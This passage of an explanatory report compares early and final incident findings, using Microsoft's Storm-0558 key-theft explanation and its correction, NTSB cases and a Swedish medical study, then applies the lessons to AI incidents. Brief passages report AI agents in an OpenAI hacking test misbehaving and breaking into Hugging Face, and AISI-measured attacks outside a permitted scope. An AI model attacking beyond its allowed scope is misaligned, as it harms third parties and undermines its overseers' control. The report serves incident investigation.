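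Finding out how the hackers had obtained the key was much harder. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including one in which the hackers had a quantum computer, and assigned a team to each. It published its answer on 6 September 2023 in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a file that records what was in a computer's memory. A software fault had let the key into the file, and staff had moved the file to a less protected network. The hackers had then taken over the account of an engineer who could open it.

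Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this "the most probable mechanism". But it presented the earlier steps as findings and wrote that its technical investigation had concluded.

Soon after publication, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the board in November 2023 but did not tell the public until 12 March 2024, 188 days after the original announcement. The correction also said that the software fault had affected whether a crash dump could leave the protected network, not whether it contained the key. Microsoft had listed the fault in September among the problems it had fixed, so it later withdrew its explanation for at least one repair. It still thought that operational errors had let the key out.

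### What the board's extra months bought

The government announced the board's review on 11 August 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* dates the report's release to 2 April 2024, nearly seven months after Microsoft's explanation. The board completed two other reviews and started a fourth.

| Review | Start | Publication | Time taken |
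|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j software flaw | February 2022 | July 2022 | About 5 months |
| Lapsus$ criminal group | December 2022 | August 2023 | About 8 months |
| Microsoft email intrusion | 11 August 2023 | 2 April 2024 | Just under 8 months |
| Salt Typhoon | December 2024 | None | Stopped after about six weeks |

These reviews were much faster than recent NTSB investigations, which took 12 to 27 months, but a developer working at OpenAI's recent pace would still release about four models in eight months.

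The board interviewed 20 organisations but did not find out how the hackers had got the key. It concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when they had got it either. The board did establish that the explanation Microsoft published in September was wrong, and it repeatedly pressed the company to correct it. Early in the review, Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because a company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't know whether the same route is still open. Customers who believed the September explanation had reason to think Microsoft had closed that route.

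The board also had time to look at Microsoft's management. Microsoft had stopped replacing its older consumer keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a major outage, and it had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. It had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, and the board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Robert Joyce, a member of the board, describes the company's decisions to give security a low priority as a root cause (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

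This conclusion holds however the hackers stole the key, because the 2016 key would have been useless in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. A board can therefore start investigating organisational responsibility before it has established the technical cause, which may take longer or prove impossible to find.

The board had no subpoena power, which limited its review. It praised Microsoft's cooperation, but when it asked in writing about the uncorrected announcement, the company replied that explaining its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. A subpoena might not have overcome that objection.

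### The review that stopped

The fourth review, of the Salt Typhoon hacks on at least nine telecoms companies, ended in January 2025, when the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the 15 on the cyber board (Krebs on Security, 2025). He cited the "misuse of resources" and said that members could reapply, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

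Seven months later, three federal agencies issued an advisory about the hackers (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). Advisories warn other targets but don't usually examine why the first victims' defences failed. In September 2026 two senators proposed a bill to create a group of officials and companies that would write voluntary security standards for telecoms (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). They had to write it without the board's account. By then the Federal Communications Commission had withdrawn the safeguards it adopted after the hack (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

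If the government had dismissed the board in the autumn of 2023 instead, Microsoft's mistaken explanation would probably have gone uncorrected for longer. An early finding is safer to rely on when a second body is still investigating the case and can contradict it.

### Preliminary and final findings in transport

Aviation investigators mostly avoid Microsoft's mistake by leaving the cause out of their preliminary reports. The final report on the Alaska Airlines door plug confirmed the preliminary finding that the four bolts had been missing.

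A preliminary report can still mislead if it repeats someone else's inference. In February 2023 a freight train carrying vinyl chloride derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and responders who feared that the tank cars would explode deliberately released and burned the contents. The NTSB's preliminary report, published later that month, stated that a rising temperature in one car suggested a dangerous chemical reaction. In 2024 the Board concluded that the reaction had not been taking place and that the burn had been unnecessary. The preliminary report came out too late to influence the responders, but for more than a year it appeared to support their decision.

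Final reports can be wrong too. According to JD Supra, the NTSB changed both its findings and its probable cause for a Cessna Citation that crashed in Indiana on 30 November 2018. The Board had originally blamed a device on the left wing. After Tamarack, the device's maker, petitioned, the Board said it could not determine why the aircraft had begun to roll. *Aviation Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXXVII*, from the blog Aviation Lessons Unlearned, which is highly critical of the NTSB, says the matter took 63 months to resolve.

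In the Citation and Microsoft cases, the correction changed the stated cause from a specific one to unknown. Extra time can make investigators less certain, which is useful if the earlier certainty was unjustified. A final report is therefore an imperfect standard for judging early ones.

Nobody appears to have compared preliminary and final findings across a large number of air accidents, and missing reports would make such a comparison difficult. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a paper, submitted to the UN's aviation agency, that found only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. Reports are missing partly because some countries have too few investigators, and early accounts from those countries may well be less reliable too. A comparison limited to accidents with final reports would therefore probably overstate the accuracy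 of early findings.

*Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* provides a small comparison from medicine. It covers the original report and the manufacturer's later investigation for each of 37 incidents involving digital health systems. In 22 cases, or 59%, the investigation classified the problem as a different type than the report had. Seven incidents kept the same classification for type, consequences and contributing factors, 29 changed on one or two of these, and one changed on all three.

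Many of the changes were refinements, so they don't imply an equally high error rate. Someone at the hospital would report that a machine had produced no output, and the manufacturer would trace this to its software or configuration. The first report described the symptom correctly but misclassified the problem. Manufacturers may also have reasons to prefer some explanations of their own products' faults, so the later version isn't necessarily more accurate.

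### Which claims need more time

How far to trust an early report depends on what it claims. The times below are rough estimates based on the cases above and the NTSB's practice.

| Kind of claim | Time usually needed | Main evidence | In the Microsoft case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | Days to weeks | Logs and recordings | Microsoft identified the technique in 11 days |
| Technical cause | Weeks to years | Surviving logs and repeated tests | Still unknown after nine months |
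| Motive | Weeks to months, if at all | Messages, interviews and patterns of behaviour | The board inferred it from the choice and timing of targets |
| Organisational responsibility | Six months to two years | Interviews, internal documents and comparison with other companies | The board reported after nearly eight months |

Early timelines contain errors as well. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that hackers had taken its data on 21 June, but later logs showed access from 6 June. It also first told the British authorities that three accounts were affected, then found more. In September 2023, *Chinese cyberspies obtained Microsoft signing key from Windows crash dump* (Paganini, 2023) still put the number of affected organisations at about 25, while the board's figure was 22. Even the board's chronology is untidy, since it has Microsoft disabling the key on 24 June and discovering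 about two days later that the hackers were using it. None of these errors changed the basic account of how the hackers read the email.

Probable cause is a judgement, even in a final report. One operator quoted by NBAA, the US trade association for business aviation, describes it as what everyone in the investigation agreed was "the most likely scenario". He overstates the parties' role, but he is right to advise reading the factual report and the docket as well.

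AI cases offer unusual evidence of motive because the agents write down much of their reasoning. This allowed METR and Redwood to correct OpenAI's early account of the Hugging Face attack within six weeks, though they had little time to check the details. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of more than 80 incidents caused by testing without adequate safeguards, according to a Politico story summarised in ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026). A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents that the summer's investigators had no right to see.

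### Why one run of a model proves little

Investigators may be able to repeat a single failed run by keeping the original random seed and settings. They need many runs with different seeds to learn how often the failure happens and what makes it more likely, because other runs with the same instructions may not fail.

Suppose a model fails in 20% of runs and an investigator suspects one line of its system prompt. She deletes the line, runs the model once and sees no failure. This is very weak evidence that the line was the cause, because the model would have passed 80% of the time anyway. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n. If deleting the line had no effect, she would still see ten clean runs in a row 11% of the time, and she would need 14 to bring that chance below 5%. At the rates AISI measured for attacks outside the permitted scope, she would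 need 9 clean runs for GPT-6 Astra and 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol to meet the same 5% threshold.

Most causes only make a failure more or less likely. If deleting the line cut the failure rate from 20% to 10%, she would need about 200 runs with the line and 200 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all 46 factors on Ezell and colleagues' list this way would take about 9,400 runs. At the usual 5% significance threshold, two or three factors would appear to matter even if none did. A team that tried a few changes in its first week and published the one that seemed to work could easily blame the wrong cause.

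AI investigators can repeat a test many times by running copies of a model at once, whereas the NTSB can't repeat an aircraft crash. With enough computing power, the work might take days rather than months. But investigators need the model and the environment it ran in. CISA could reproduce how Storm-0558 had extracted email but not how it had forged the tokens, because it didn't have the stolen key. METR and Redwood had a similar problem with OpenAI's deactivated research model. Groups of agents are even harder to retest. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board influenced one another, so they count as one run for questions about how they worked together, and a proper repeat would mean running the whole group again.

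### Acting too early and waiting too long

Acting on a wrong finding wastes the repair work and can end the search for the real fault. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023), a study of failures in cloud software, found that incidents with the same or similar causes often recur within a short period, and suggests that this can happen when the first response doesn't resolve the cause.

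If a developer waits to learn the cause of a fault before acting, the faulty system keeps running. OpenAI let its hacking test continue after the warning of 27 June, 14 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Its staff could have stopped the test without knowing why the agents were misbehaving.

A simple calculation shows how sure investigators need to be. Measure every cost in weeks of harm from the fault. Let r be the chance that the early finding is right, w the wait for the final one, k the cost of the repair, and d the extra delay if a wrong finding makes people stop looking. Waiting costs w + k. Acting now costs k and, if the finding is wrong, a further w + d + k. Acting is cheaper on average when

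r > (d + k) / (w + d + k).

With an early finding at six weeks and a final one at 52, w is 46. This example assumes that a wrong finding would delay the right one by 26 weeks. If the repair has almost no downside, acting on the early finding makes sense when it has a better than 36% chance of being right. If the repair is as bad as 20 weeks of harm, the threshold is 50%. For a drastic measure such as withdrawing a popular model, which might be as bad as 200 weeks of harm, it is 83%.

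The formula assumes that the final report is always right, which makes waiting look better than it is. It also assumes that a wrong repair does no damage, which makes acting early look better than it is. A hurried repair can do harm even when the finding behind it is correct. According to a newspaper report citing three unnamed sources, Wall Street executives and the US National Security Agency told members of Congress in November 2026 that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI models had temporarily overwhelmed systems. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026) relayed the report.

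The safest early measures work whatever the cause turns out to be. Microsoft disabled the stolen key without knowing how the hackers had obtained it, and they almost immediately turned to phishing, a sign that this had worked. Microsoft also replaced other signing keys. It could not tell from either step whether the hackers had taken anything else.

### Whether readers keep to the facts

An early report can state facts and leave out causes, but readers sometimes miss the difference. In 2019 a jet carrying the former racing driver Dale Earnhardt Jr. crashed on landing in Tennessee. NBC News reported that the NTSB had blamed a "mechanical malfunction" in its preliminary report. According to Plane & Pilot's *Going Direct*, the NTSB had not mentioned one, and NBC had probably mistaken the collapse of the landing gear in a very hard landing for the cause of the crash. In its final report, the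 NTSB blamed the pilots for continuing an unstable approach.

Some coverage also dropped Microsoft's qualification. ITPro's *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks* stated a probable mechanism as fact in its headline, and so did Paganini. The journalists were only partly to blame, because Microsoft had hedged its account of the theft but not its claim that the crash dump existed. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* later added a note about the correction.

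These cases are memorable because the coverage went wrong, so they don't show how often readers overreach. They suggest that leaving out the cause isn't enough, since readers will supply one. An early report on an AI failure could list, next to the facts, the main explanations investigators haven't yet ruled out and the runs they haven't done. A cautious reader at another company would then know which of its own systems to check.

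Investigators should also commit to a deadline for corrections. Two weeks from the discovery of an error seems reasonable, with the correction on the same page as the original. Microsoft did put its correction on the original page, but under that rule it would have appeared in the autumn of 2023 instead of the following March.
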